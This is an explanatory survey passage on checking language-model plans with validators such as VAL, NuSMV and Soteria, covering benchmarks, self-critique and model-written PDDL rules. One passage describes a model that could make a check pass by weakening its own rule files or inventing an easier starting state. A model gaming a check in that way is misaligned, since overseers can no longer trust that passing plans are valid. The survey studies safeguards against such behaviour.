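### Complete plans and step-by-step acting

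A validator can also check each action as an agent takes it. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published a comparison of the two approaches on 50 tasks in five domains. The models read each task in English, while a hidden PDDL model determined whether every action was applicable and whether the goal held at the end. Three of the domains are standard: Blocksworld, a robot that carries balls between rooms, and package delivery. The researchers wrote the other two, about computer servers and hospital beds, so that models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

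The study examined prompting methods and agent designs meant to improve a model's planning from outside. The researchers chose four models that are not reasoning models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite), because reasoning models already do part of that work themselves. All four were also old by then, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

In one of the server tasks, two servers share three batches of traffic, one of which has no server yet. The goal is to have all three on the first server and to switch the second one off. A valid plan has four steps:

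1. Take batch 2 off server 2.
2. Assign batch 2 to server 1.
3. Assign batch 3 to server 1.
4. Switch off server 2.

If an agent starts by switching off server 2, VAL reports that the server's load is 1 when the rule requires 0.

In 1,200 of the study's 1,800 runs, the model had to write a complete plan in advance. In the other 600, it acted step by step through tools. Some tools showed it the current state without changing anything, and another carried out an action. A request with a misspelled name only produced an error message, but a single inapplicable action ended the run. The researchers chose this rule because in real use such an action might be unsafe or physically impossible.

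| | Complete plan first | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Best result on the 40 solvable tasks | 77.5% (31 tasks) | 40% (16 tasks) |
| Failed runs on solvable tasks with an inapplicable action | 89% | 84% |
| Unsolvable tasks recognised | 22 of 240 runs | 10 of 120 runs |

GPT-4o had the best results for both complete plans and acting. With only 40 tasks, these results are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 65–90% for complete plans and 25–55% for acting. But all four models did worse when acting than when planning first.

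The agents seldom checked the state between one action and the next, although their instructions advised them to look when unsure. They did so before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the runs with at least one action, the agent never checked the state.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that, in their set-up, an agent acting step by step need never do worse than one that plans first. The agent can begin with four requests that reveal the objects, the rules, the starting state and the goal, which is everything a model writing a complete plan would know. It can then write the same plan privately, carry out the actions in order, and report that it has finished. Nothing in these worlds happens by chance, so a valid plan works when the agent carries it out.

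The agent also has to stay within a limit on the number of requests. If the plan has $L$ steps and the shortest valid plan has $L^*$, the agent needs

$$4 + L + 1 \le \max(20,\ 3L^*).$$

A shortest plan always meets this condition. If $L^*$ is 15 or less, $L^* + 5$ is at most 20, and if $L^*$ is greater than 15, $L^* + 5$ is less than $3L^*$. Every successful complete plan in the study also met the condition.

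The proof shows that a good enough agent exists, so the drop from 77.5% to 40% must come from the model or the program that connects it to the tools, not from the environment. Observing the environment too little can't fully explain the drop, since a model that writes a complete plan in advance never observes it at all. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a full plan. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told the agents to propose one action at a time and didn't suggest writing a plan first.

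The size of the gap also depends on the rule that one inapplicable action ends the run. In the experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues, an impossible request only produced an error, and an agent running on GPT-5.4 recovered from most of these errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that acting step by step would look better if an inapplicable action only produced an error.

The prompting methods and agent designs made less difference than the choice of model. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before writing its plan raised its success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, the largest gain in the study, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tree of Thoughts, which has the model propose and score several continuations of a plan, used about 22 times as much text as a plain request and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

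One agent design added a critic, a second copy of the same model that reviewed each action before it was carried out. This design never improved on the basic agent. Inapplicable actions ended 66% of the runs on solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic also used up requests by rejecting proposals, and 15% of runs hit the request limit, compared with 0.6% for the basic agent. It had the same record as the agent and no direct access to the state, which may be why it missed the same errors. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend replacing the critic with a validator. This would turn every fatal action in their set-up into an error message, though they didn't test whether the agents would then recover.

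### Tasks that have no solution

Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, usually because of one small change. In a delivery task, for example, the researchers removed the only truck in the destination city. One Blocksworld task asked for a tower in which every block sits on another, leaving none at the bottom. The instructions told the models how to answer that a task had no solution.

The models correctly called an unsolvable task impossible in only 32 of 360 runs. When they wrote complete plans, more than half of their correct answers came from a single task, in which the robot could never pick up a ball. They nearly always attempted the unsolvable tasks, and when they acted step by step, about nine in ten of these attempts ended with an inapplicable action. They called a solvable task impossible in just one of 1,440 runs.

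A benchmark that contains only solvable tasks can't show whether a model recognises impossible ones. GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning had the best score on the solvable tasks but recognised only three of the ten impossible ones. Early reasoning models had the same problem. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite a test in which o1-preview, from 2024, recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Neither figure shows how well the newest models do.

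### Sending the error back to the model

When VAL rejects a plan, its report of which action failed and which precondition was unmet can become part of the next prompt, and the model writes a new plan. The loop ends when VAL accepts a plan or the attempts run out. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) names this arrangement LLM-Modulo and extends it to several checkers at once, including people. The language model can also translate plans into the form a checker needs or help an expert write the domain model, but the checkers make the final decision on whether a plan is correct.

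Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried such a loop with GPT-4 in 2023. They took 50 problems from each of three domains, all ones where GPT-4's first plan had failed, and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback. The last column below combines the repairs with the original scores, assuming each set of 50 was typical of the failures in its domain.

| Domain | Valid at the first attempt | Failures repaired | Implied total |
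|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 41 of 50 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 74% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4% | 5 of 50 | 14% |

These are large gains for the two ordinary domains, and successful repairs took fewer than four rounds on average. The loop helped little on renamed Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rarely wrote a valid plan on its first attempt.

The gains don't prove that GPT-4 understood the error messages, because it also had 15 more chances to be right. Suppose that each new attempt succeeded with probability $p$, regardless of the feedback. To solve 82% of the problems within 15 attempts, $p$ would have to satisfy

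$$1 - (1-p)^{15} = 0.82,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.11$. Blind retries with a success rate of only 11% could therefore have produced the same total. They would have taken about six rounds on average when they succeeded, though, and GPT-4 took 3.7. This suggests that the feedback helped, or that some of the problems were much easier than others. A comparison with retries that say only "wrong, try again" would settle the matter.

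*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) warns against having a person prompt the model repeatedly until the plan is right, because a person who knows the answer may steer the model towards it and so do the planning themselves. It compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. VAL's messages identify only the violated rule, so they can't give away a solution this way.

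Reasoning models can work in the same loop. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) pairs OpenAI's o1 with external checkers on hard problems, including Blocksworld plans of at least 20 steps. Plans from o1 alone are not guaranteed to be correct, but the combined system returns only plans that the checker has accepted. In some domains, a smaller and cheaper model in the loop did as well or better.

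This guarantee depends on the checker's accuracy, and false passes matter more on harder tasks, where fewer of the model's plans are good. Take again a check that accepts 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Suppose only 5% of the model's plans for a hard task are good, and the model keeps trying until the check accepts one. On each attempt, the chance of accepting a good plan is $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$, and the chance of accepting a bad one is $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$, so two thirds of the accepted plans would be bad. If the check had no false passes, every accepted plan would be good, however many attempts it took.

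A domain model complete enough for VAL is usually complete enough for a planner too, so it is worth checking whether LAMA can solve the problem in a few seconds before building a loop around a language model. The loop makes more sense where planners struggle, as in Childsnack, or where the written rules cover only part of what makes a plan good and the language model has to supply the rest.

### Validators during writing and training

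A validator can also check a plan while the model is still writing it. Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues did this in *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation* with PlanGPT, a small language model trained only on planning problems. The program develops ten partial plans side by side, and the validator tests each new action as soon as it is complete. If the action can't be applied at that point in the plan, the program sets its probability to zero and continues with the next most likely one.

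In one example, the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to picking up a red block and 0.3 to picking up the yellow block on top of it. On its own, it would choose the red block and ruin the plan, but the validator makes it pick up the yellow one instead.

On more than 6,000 test problems per domain, the method raised the share of valid plans from 63.7% to 79.5% in Logistics and from 91.0% to 97.3% in Depots, which combines delivery and stacking. Writing a plan took ten seconds on average, and the method added four or five. In the domains for which the researchers gave a breakdown of results, no finished plan contained an inapplicable action.

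The number of executable plans that missed the goal rose from 1,126 to 1,360 in Logistics and from 75 to 189 in Depots. Removing inapplicable actions keeps a plan executable, but it doesn't ensure that the next action is useful. The method also requires control over how the model chooses each word, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

VAL's verdict can serve as a reward in training. The model writes plans, VAL checks them, and the training program adjusts the model so that it writes accepted plans more often. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) uses VAL in this way and examines whether the benefit extends to domains outside the training set, since a model could learn patterns specific to Blocksworld without getting better at planning elsewhere.

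A validator suits this job because a problem can have many valid plans, and a program that compared the model's answer with a single reference plan would reject the others. *ProtoReasoning* (2025) counts any plan that passes VAL as correct, and adds conditions for special exercises. For example, a model asked to put a jumbled plan in order must use exactly the actions it received.

A validator's errors do more harm in training than in a competition, where wrongly accepting a plan makes one score wrong. If VAL wrongly accepts a plan during training, the model is rewarded for the mistake and may learn to repeat it.

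### From small worlds to open-ended tasks

Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two tasks. The first is to find out which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes. The second is to choose and order the actions so that they don't interfere with one another. PlanBench and the tests that followed it provide the information about actions in the prompt and measure only the second task.

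Everyday requests often depend more on knowing which rules apply than on making a plan that follows them. The plan for selling a share in an apartment, for example, left out the 30-day wait. A model with a perfect Blocksworld score could make the same mistake, because Blocksworld doesn't test knowledge of property law. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues thought that language models' broad knowledge gave them the advantage in knowing the rules, but that they were very bad at planning with them. Corrêa and colleagues' results show that the best models have since become good at planning too, at least when the rules they are given are complete.

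The test environments are also unusually easy. In the tasks used by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the agent can see the whole state, every action has exactly the stated effect, and nobody else interferes. Failures are informative because a bad sensor or a changed price can't have caused them, but a pass is weaker evidence that the agent could handle a real booking or repair, where these problems do occur.

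As an invented example, suppose a model has all the relevant preconditions for 70% of the requests it receives and orders the steps correctly for 95% of those. About 67% of its plans will then be valid. Perfect ordering would raise that figure only to 70%, while having every relevant precondition would raise it to 95%. For a model that already passes most formal planning tests, missing preconditions, which VAL can't detect, are likely to be a larger problem than ordering mistakes.

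Scores on formal tests should best predict performance on work whose rules are already complete and explicit, such as moving traffic between servers. For a recipe or a legal procedure, someone first has to write the domain model.

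## Language models as checkers and as authors of the rules

VAL needs a domain model, and most tasks come without one. A language model can help by judging directly whether the plan will work, or by translating the plan and the rules into a formal language that an ordinary program can check.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, compared two ways of using language models to check the same plans. They took a PlanBench task that describes the rules, starting state, goal and proposed plan in English, and simplified it so that the only possible answers were "valid" and "invalid". GPT-4o and GPT-5 either answered directly or translated the question for NuSMV, a program that checks formal descriptions of systems.

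### A plan as a Kripke structure

NuSMV is a *model checker*. It takes a description of how a system can move from state to state and a formula that every run of the system should satisfy. It then searches for a run that breaks the formula and, if it finds one, prints it as a counterexample.

The description defines a *Kripke structure*, $K = (S, S_0, R, L)$, where $S$ is the set of states, $S_0$ contains the possible starting states, $R$ specifies which states can follow each state, and $L$ lists the facts true in each state. A plan without branches gives a chain, with one new state after each step.

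The formula is in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic:

- $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the next state.
- $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or in some later state.
- $G\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now and in every later state.
- $\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ holds at some point and $\varphi_1$ holds until then.

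For a small example, take a task from Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs of the same colours. Suppose that the arm is at the green peg, which holds a red ring with a blue ring on top of it. The goal is to have the red ring on the red peg, and a language model proposes three steps:

1. Pick up the red ring.
2. Move to the red peg.
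3. Place the ring.

The plan fails because the blue ring is in the way. According to Laule and colleagues, language models often make this mistake.

The translation below follows Ramani and colleagues' method. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, a counter tracks how far the plan has got, and each precondition limits when a variable can change. NuSMV ignores anything after two hyphens on a line.

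```
MODULE main
VAR
  stage   : 0..3;      -- Number of steps completed
  covered : boolean;   -- The blue ring lies on the red one
  held    : boolean;   -- The gripper holds the red ring
  at_red  : boolean;   -- The arm is at the red peg
  placed  : boolean;   -- The red ring is on the red peg
ASSIGN
  init(stage)   := 0;
  init(covered) := TRUE;
  init(held)    := FALSE;
  init(at_red)  := FALSE;
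  init(placed)  := FALSE;
  next(stage)   := case stage < 3 : stage + 1; TRUE : stage; esac;
  next(covered) := covered;
  next(held)    := case
      stage = 0 & !covered : TRUE;   -- Step 1 needs an uncovered ring
      stage = 2            : FALSE;  -- Step 3 opens the gripper
      TRUE                 : held;   -- Otherwise nothing changes
    esac;
  next(at_red)  := case stage = 1 : TRUE; TRUE : at_red; esac;
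  next(placed)  := case
      stage = 2 & held & at_red : TRUE;   -- Step 3 needs a held ring
      TRUE                      : placed;
    esac;
LTLSPEC F placed       -- The goal: at some point, the ring is placed
```

Because `covered` is true, step 1 has no effect and the gripper stays empty. Step 3 then has nothing to place, `placed` never becomes true, and NuSMV reports that the formula is false.

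This kind of translation is more lenient than VAL. $F\,\text{placed}$ is true if the ring is on the red peg at any time, so a plan that put it there and then took it away again would pass. An impossible step simply has no effect, so a plan can also pass if it contains an impossible step that the goal doesn't depend on. Two stricter formulas prevent this:

$$F(\text{stage}=3 \land \text{placed}) \qquad\qquad G(\text{stage}=0 \rightarrow \lnot\,\text{covered})$$

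The formula on the left requires the goal to hold after the plan ends. The one on the right requires the red ring to be uncovered when step 1 is due. Every other step would need a similar formula for its own preconditions.

### Direct judging against formal checking

Ramani and colleagues scored both routes with four measures. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted plans that were valid, so false passes lower it. Recall is the share of valid plans that the check accepted, so false alarms lower it. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$.

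| | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-5, formal | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.4% | 93.3% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4o, formal | 34.6% | 52.1% | 59.2% | 45.5% | 51.5% |

GPT-5 reached an F1 of 96.3% when it translated plans for NuSMV to check, but it did better when it answered the question directly, which took a third of the time. The NuSMV scores also exclude plans that got no verdict because NuSMV couldn't parse the translation. If those plans count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV drops from 96% to about 89%.

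The formal route also rejected many more good plans than direct judgement did. Going by the percentages, out of 1,000 plans, GPT-5 judging directly passed about two bad plans and rejected about two good ones. Its formal route passed about three bad plans, rejected about 36 good ones and gave no verdict on about 69.

GPT-4o's formal route was much worse. About 41% of the plans it accepted were invalid, and its accuracy was 52%, lower than the 56% it would have scored by calling every plan valid. NuSMV applies its rules exactly, but its result is of little use when the file it receives misdescribes the plan.

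Ramani and colleagues argue that formal checking offers guarantees that a language model's opinion lacks. But the guarantee covers only the translation, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the plan. Formal checking still produces a file that a person can inspect and, for a rejected plan, a counterexample they can follow step by step.

Their test also avoids the problem of missing rules, because PlanBench's questions state every precondition. GPT-5 made many more mistakes when Rahmani and colleagues had it judge everyday how-to procedures, which come without such rules. Disagreement among the people who labelled those procedures may explain part of the difference, but GPT-5's incomplete knowledge of the rules is probably a cause too.

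### Why self-critique sometimes makes plans worse

A language model can also judge its own plans and rewrite the ones it rejects. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds, with up to 15 rounds per problem. The four kinds were Blocksworld, its renamed version, graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours, and the Game of 24, in which four numbers must be combined by arithmetic to make 24. In a separate test, they measured how often GPT-4 rejected good and bad answers.

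| | First answer correct | Correct after self-critique | Good answers rejected | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 15% | 81% |
| Renamed Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 97% | 99% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 96% | 93% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 21% | 90% |

Self-critique lowered three of the four scores. Each test had 100 problems, so the small drops in renamed Blocksworld and the Game of 24 could be due to chance, but the drop in graph colouring is too large for that.

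A short calculation shows when a round of self-critique helps. Suppose that a share $p$ of first answers is correct, that the critic rejects a share $g$ of good answers and $b$ of bad ones, and that each rewrite is correct with probability $q$. One round then changes the share of correct answers by

$$(1-p)\,b\,q \;-\; p\,g\,(1-q).$$

The first term counts the bad answers that the round repairs, and the second counts the good answers that it ruins. If a rewrite is exactly as likely to be right as a first attempt, so that $q = p$, the change is

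$$p(1-p)(b-g).$$

Under that assumption, self-critique helps only if the critic rejects bad answers more often than good ones. GPT-4 did so in Blocksworld. In renamed Blocksworld and graph colouring it rejected almost everything, so its verdicts gave almost no information about which answers were good. The formula predicts hardly any change there, so the later answers in graph colouring were probably worse than the first ones. GPT-4's critiques may have contributed to this, since they often mentioned nonexistent connections between points.

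When VAL was the critic instead, GPT-4 reached 87% on Blocksworld if the feedback described the first error, but only 60% if it indicated only that the plan was wrong. Fifteen fresh attempts without feedback reached 68%. The content of the feedback therefore mattered in Blocksworld but made little difference in the other domains.

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of several models from 2024, reports large gains from self-critique. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when each verdict was the majority of five votes. The same loop with VAL's verdicts reached 91.5%, so a perfect critic would have added little. In Logistics, self-critique raised the score from 60.7% to 93.2%.

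Bohnet and colleagues' prompt includes the domain model and tells the language model to look up each action's preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. VAL checks plans the same way. To see which instructions mattered, the researchers removed parts of the prompt and tested each version on 1,000 problems with up to seven blocks. About 56% of the first plans were correct.

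| Critique prompt | Correct after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Domain model and three steps per action | 79.5% |
| Three steps, without the domain model | 74.4% |
| Only "verify each action" | 64.0% |
| Only "verify the plan", with reasoning | 57.5% |

The gain nearly disappeared with the vaguest prompt. Leaving out the domain model reduced it less, but Blocksworld is such a common exercise that the language model may have learned its rules in training. Leaving out the rules would probably matter more for a business's refund policy, which the model is less likely to have seen.

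These results explain part of the disagreement with Stechly and colleagues. A critic that writes out each state is more likely to detect a failed precondition than one that reads the plan and gives an overall impression. False alarms were also very rare in Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, so the loop seldom rejected a good plan, and most of the remaining errors were false passes. The model's ability also matters, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. But the studies used different models and prompts, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

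### Judging household tasks

*Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 100 sequences of actions that people had carried out in a simulated home. One model, the judge, marked steps to remove and places where a step was missing, and another revised the sequence. The judge worked without a simulator or written preconditions. The paper reports up to 90% recall and 100% precision.

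Precision and recall mean something different in this study, because they count faulty steps instead of valid plans. Recall is the share of faults that the judge found, and precision is the share of its objections that were justified. The two headline figures also come from different pairs of models:

| Judge | Reviser | Faults found (recall) | Objections justified (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
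| GPT o4-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 2.5 | 89% | 99% |

DeepSeek-R1 made no unjustified objections but missed about a third of the faults. Gemini 2.5 had the best balance between finding faults and avoiding unjustified objections. A simple rule-based program, tested in a single pass, found only 22% of the faults.

Many of the faults were unnecessary steps, such as picking up a remote control during a cooking task. VAL would accept that step if the remote control was within reach. Hariharan and colleagues therefore show mainly that language models can tell which steps don't belong in a task. The models need general knowledge to do this, but no domain model. The study is weaker evidence that they notice failed preconditions.

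The judges' mistakes could still make a plan invalid. In one case, a judge flagged a step in which someone setting a table picked up a plate a second time, although the step was justified. If the reviser automatically removes such a step, later steps may become impossible.

### Translations that parse but mean something else

Translating a task into PDDL fails differently, because the result can be valid PDDL and still describe a different task. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) measured how often this happens by giving language models a correct domain model and an English description of a problem, and asking them to write the problem file.

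Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% could be parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model the researchers trained for the task reached 34.2%. About three quarters of GPT-4o's solvable files therefore did not match the problem in the description. A planner could still solve these files and VAL would accept the plans, so neither program would reveal the mistake.

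Zuo and colleagues tested each file's meaning by comparing it with a correct file. Their program turns both into graphs of objects and facts, adds any goal facts that the file leaves implicit, and checks whether the graphs match. This works only in a benchmark, because a user who already had the correct file wouldn't need a translation.

Many of the errors came from GPT-4o and other models adding object types that the domain model did not use. Scores rose sharply when the researchers ignored these extra types, so the 24.8% figure exaggerates how often the models misunderstood the task itself.

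Newer models do far better. In 2026, Rosa, Santos and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on sets of about 60 problems from similar domains, with up to two rounds of repair (*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*). Between 93% and 100% of the files the models wrote had the right meaning. Planetarium's figures, which Dantas and colleagues cite when they call specification the bottleneck in checking agents' plans, no longer describe what the best models can do on such problems.

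Problems with durations and quantities remain harder. On these, planners could solve nearly all the files that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 wrote, but only 7–25% of the files matched the reference. The comparison is strict and can reject a correct file because it is worded differently, so the share of correct files may be higher. Typical faults included leaving out starting quantities and not stating what the plan should minimise.

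Asking a language model to judge the translation is not a reliable remedy, at least with a small model. Rosa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to compare files with their descriptions, then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. The model was right in 13 cases. It wrongly accepted three of the seven unfaithful files and wrongly rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones.

### How one missing precondition lets a bad plan pass

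In these translation tests, the domain model was correct from the start. A language model that also has to write the domain model can leave out a precondition. In the ring example, if it leaves out the rule that a ring can't be picked up while another lies on top of it, the line for step 1 changes from `stage = 0 & !covered : TRUE` to `stage = 0 : TRUE`, and everything else stays the same.

| | With the precondition | Without it |
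|---|---|---|
| Start | Red ring under blue ring, gripper empty | Red ring under blue ring, gripper empty |
| After step 1 | No change | Gripper holds the red ring |
| After step 2 | Arm at the red peg, gripper empty | Arm at the red peg with the red ring |
| After step 3 | Red ring still on the green peg | Red ring on the red peg |
| NuSMV's verdict | Formula false | Formula true |

NuSMV works correctly in both cases. Without the precondition, the model allows the red ring to pass through the blue one, and the plan reaches its goal.

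A missing precondition is hard to notice because the check succeeds. But if the rules are too strict, the planner often finds no plan, which gives somebody a reason to look for the cause.

Automatic repair can make this worse. If a language model may edit its files until a planner succeeds, it can easily reach that point by weakening them. Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, in *LAPI(S)2*, describe a system that repairs its own PDDL automatically. Its prompts forbid changes to the starting state, because the language model might otherwise remove an error by inventing an easier starting state.

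### When one model writes both the plan and the rules

A bad plan passes if it breaks a precondition that the rules leave out. The chance of this is

$$P(\text{plan breaks it}) \times P(\text{rules omit it} \mid \text{plan breaks it}).$$

The chance that the rules omit a precondition the plan breaks depends on who writes the rules. As an invented example, suppose that a model writes the plans and 10% of them break some precondition. If somebody else writes the rules and omits the relevant precondition 10% of the time, regardless of the plan, 1% of all plans wrongly pass because of the omission. If the model also writes the rules, the precondition may be missing from both the plan and the rules for the same reason. If the rules omit it for 80% of the plans that break it, the share rises to 8%.

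For example, a language model planning the sale of a share in an apartment will leave out the 30-day wait for the co-owners if it doesn't know about it. If it then writes the domain model, it will probably not make the wait a precondition of the final signature, so VAL will accept the plan.

In many systems the language model writes only the rules, and a planner finds the plan. The planner is designed to return only plans that satisfy those rules, so checking a plan against them can reveal a bug in the planner but not a fault in the rules.

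Musumeci and colleagues measured how often plans that pass a check against model-written rules fail under the true rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the domain models and problem files for 20 problems in each of seven standard domains. All the resulting plans passed the check against the generated rules, but only 73% worked in a simulator that used the true rules. The share that worked ranged from 90% in Blocksworld to 35% in Storage, a domain about moving crates.

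This was the best version of the system, and it had already used error messages from the simulator to correct its rules. Versions without those messages produced no plans that worked in the simulator, and neither did GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 when they wrote plans directly. These models can probably plan in Blocksworld, since GPT-4 solved a third of the problems there in 2023 when it had the rules. A score of zero in every domain suggests that the plans didn't fit the simulator's actions or conventions. A language model also had to match the generated names to the simulator's names, so some of the 27% may be matching errors.

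### Testing the rules independently

Running plans in a simulator that somebody else built can reveal faults in the rules. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that first checks a plan against its PDDL rules and then runs it in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The simulator reports whether each action succeeded, failed because the object wasn't there, or was impossible in the current state, such as opening a container that was already open. If a plan passes the first check but fails in the simulator, the rules may be wrong, so the system revises both the rules and the plan.

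In Laule and colleagues' system, a language model wrote the rules and a planner used them to find plans. The model received a short description that listed the available actions but left out their preconditions and effects. A simulator was used only to mark the final plans, so the system could not adapt its rules to the test. On 106 problems in four domains, 89.6% of the plans worked in the simulator, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier translation methods and 74.5% when language models wrote the plans directly. Rules written by a language model can therefore be good enough to plan with. However, three of the four domains are standard, and the model may have remembered their rules from its training data.

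Their system also includes a critic, a language model that is given the task description and the plan but not the generated rules. Because the critic doesn't see the rules, it can flag a plan in which the arm picks up a ring that lies under another, even if the rules allow this. Hiding the rules doesn't help if the critic and the model that wrote them have the same gap in knowledge, which is likely if they are the same model.

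Simulated runs reveal a missing precondition only if one of the plans happens to break it. If one plan in 20 would do so, the chance that ten test plans all miss the fault is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

It takes 59 such plans to have a 95% chance of finding it.

Testers can find missing preconditions faster by checking plans that are meant to fail. In the rings example, a tester could write a plan that picks up the lower of two rings. If that plan passes the check, a precondition is missing. Testers can also find rules that are too strict by checking plans that are known to work, since all of these should pass. Running only the planner's own plans in a simulator can't reveal this second fault, because the planner never produces a plan that the rules forbid.

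Knowledge of which plans should fail has to come from outside the language model that wrote the rules. It can come from a simulator, records of past failures or a person who knows the task. There is no simulator for the sale of an apartment, so a lawyer would have to read the rules. That is a lot of work for a single sale, but it can be worthwhile when the same few actions occur in thousands of plans. For instance, a customer-service agent uses the same tools repeatedly, and a system called Soteria checks such an agent's plans against tool rules that people have reviewed.

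## Soteria: checking a service agent's plan before it calls a tool

Soteria is a system for agents that must follow a company's rules when they change bookings and orders. A language model writes a plan, and a program checks every branch of it against written rules before the agent calls any tool. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the system with four language models on airline, retail and office tasks.

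The approach is similar to how VAL checks PDDL plans. However, an agent learns much of what it needs, such as a booking's age, only during the run, so its plan needs branches. Many company rules also concern the order of calls, which a precondition on a single action doesn't directly express.

### Tool contracts and policy rules

In Soteria, each tool the agent can call has a contract consisting of a precondition on the data the tool receives and a postcondition on the data it returns. For instance, a payment tool's precondition may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and its postcondition may require that the tool return a confirmation number.

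Contracts cover one call at a time. The airline's cancellation tool doesn't enforce company policy and will cancel a reservation even if the policy forbids it. Soteria therefore has separate policy rules about the sequence of calls. Under one of them, an agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that nobody has flown any part of it:

$$\forall c \in \text{Cancel}\ \ \exists c' \in \text{NoFlown}:\quad c' \prec c \ \land\ c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \ \land\ c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

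Every call $c$ that cancels a reservation must come after a call $c'$ to the tool NoFlown that used the same reservation number and returned "true". The sign $\prec$ means "came before". A PDDL model could get much the same effect with an added fact such as "checked", which NoFlown makes true and Cancel requires.

Other rules concern where data comes from. For example, a refund amount must derive from a reservation the agent has looked up, so the language model can't make up a figure. To check this, Soteria records which tools' results went into each piece of data.

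### A cancellation plan that omits a check

Suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline's policy, the agent may cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and nobody has flown any of the flights.

The language model writes its plan as a set of states joined by transitions. A transition can include one tool call, and it can have a *guard*, a condition that must be true for the agent to take it. He and colleagues call such a plan a guarded transition system. Their example of a faulty plan works like this, where $h$ is the number of hours since booking:

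| State | What the agent does there | What is certain on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | Looks up RES123 | The reservation number is valid |
| CHECK_AGE | Calculates $h$ | The agent has the record for RES123 |
| CHECK_RULES | Goes to DO_CANCEL if $h \le 24$, otherwise to NOT_PERMITTED | The agent has the record and $h$ |
| DO_CANCEL | Cancels the reservation | The same, and $h \le 24$ |
| DONE | Stops | The reservation is cancelled |
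| NOT_PERMITTED | Stops without cancelling | $h > 24$, and the reservation is unchanged |

The plan handles the time limit correctly and would look fine to most readers, but it never calls NoFlown.

VAL can track one definite state through a plan because the problem file gives every fact. Nobody knows the value of $h$ before the run, so Soteria's verifier carries forward a condition that covers every value the data could have. This condition is the *symbolic state*, $\Sigma(s)$, and the last column of the table describes it in words. A transition from state $s$ to state $s'$ with guard $g$ contributes

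$$\Sigma_{s \to s'}(s') = \delta(\Sigma(s) \land g),$$

where $\delta$ adds whatever the action establishes. For a tool call, that is the tool's postcondition. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their conditions with "or".

Soteria turns each check into a logical statement and passes it to Dafny, a program that tries to prove such statements automatically. The first check concerns contracts. Wherever the plan calls a tool $a$ with data $v$, the symbolic state and the guard must imply the tool's precondition $P_a$:

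$$\Sigma(s) \land g \Rightarrow P_a(v).$$

The second check is for progress. The agent must be able to reach every state along some path, and it must never arrive at a state where no guard is true. For a state with guards $g_1, \dots, g_n$, this means that

$$\Sigma(s) \Rightarrow (g_1 \lor \dots \lor g_n).$$

The faulty plan passes the check because either $h \le 24$ or $h > 24$ always holds. If the plan used $h < 24$ and $h > 24$ instead, the agent would have no next step for a booking exactly 24 hours old, and the check would fail.

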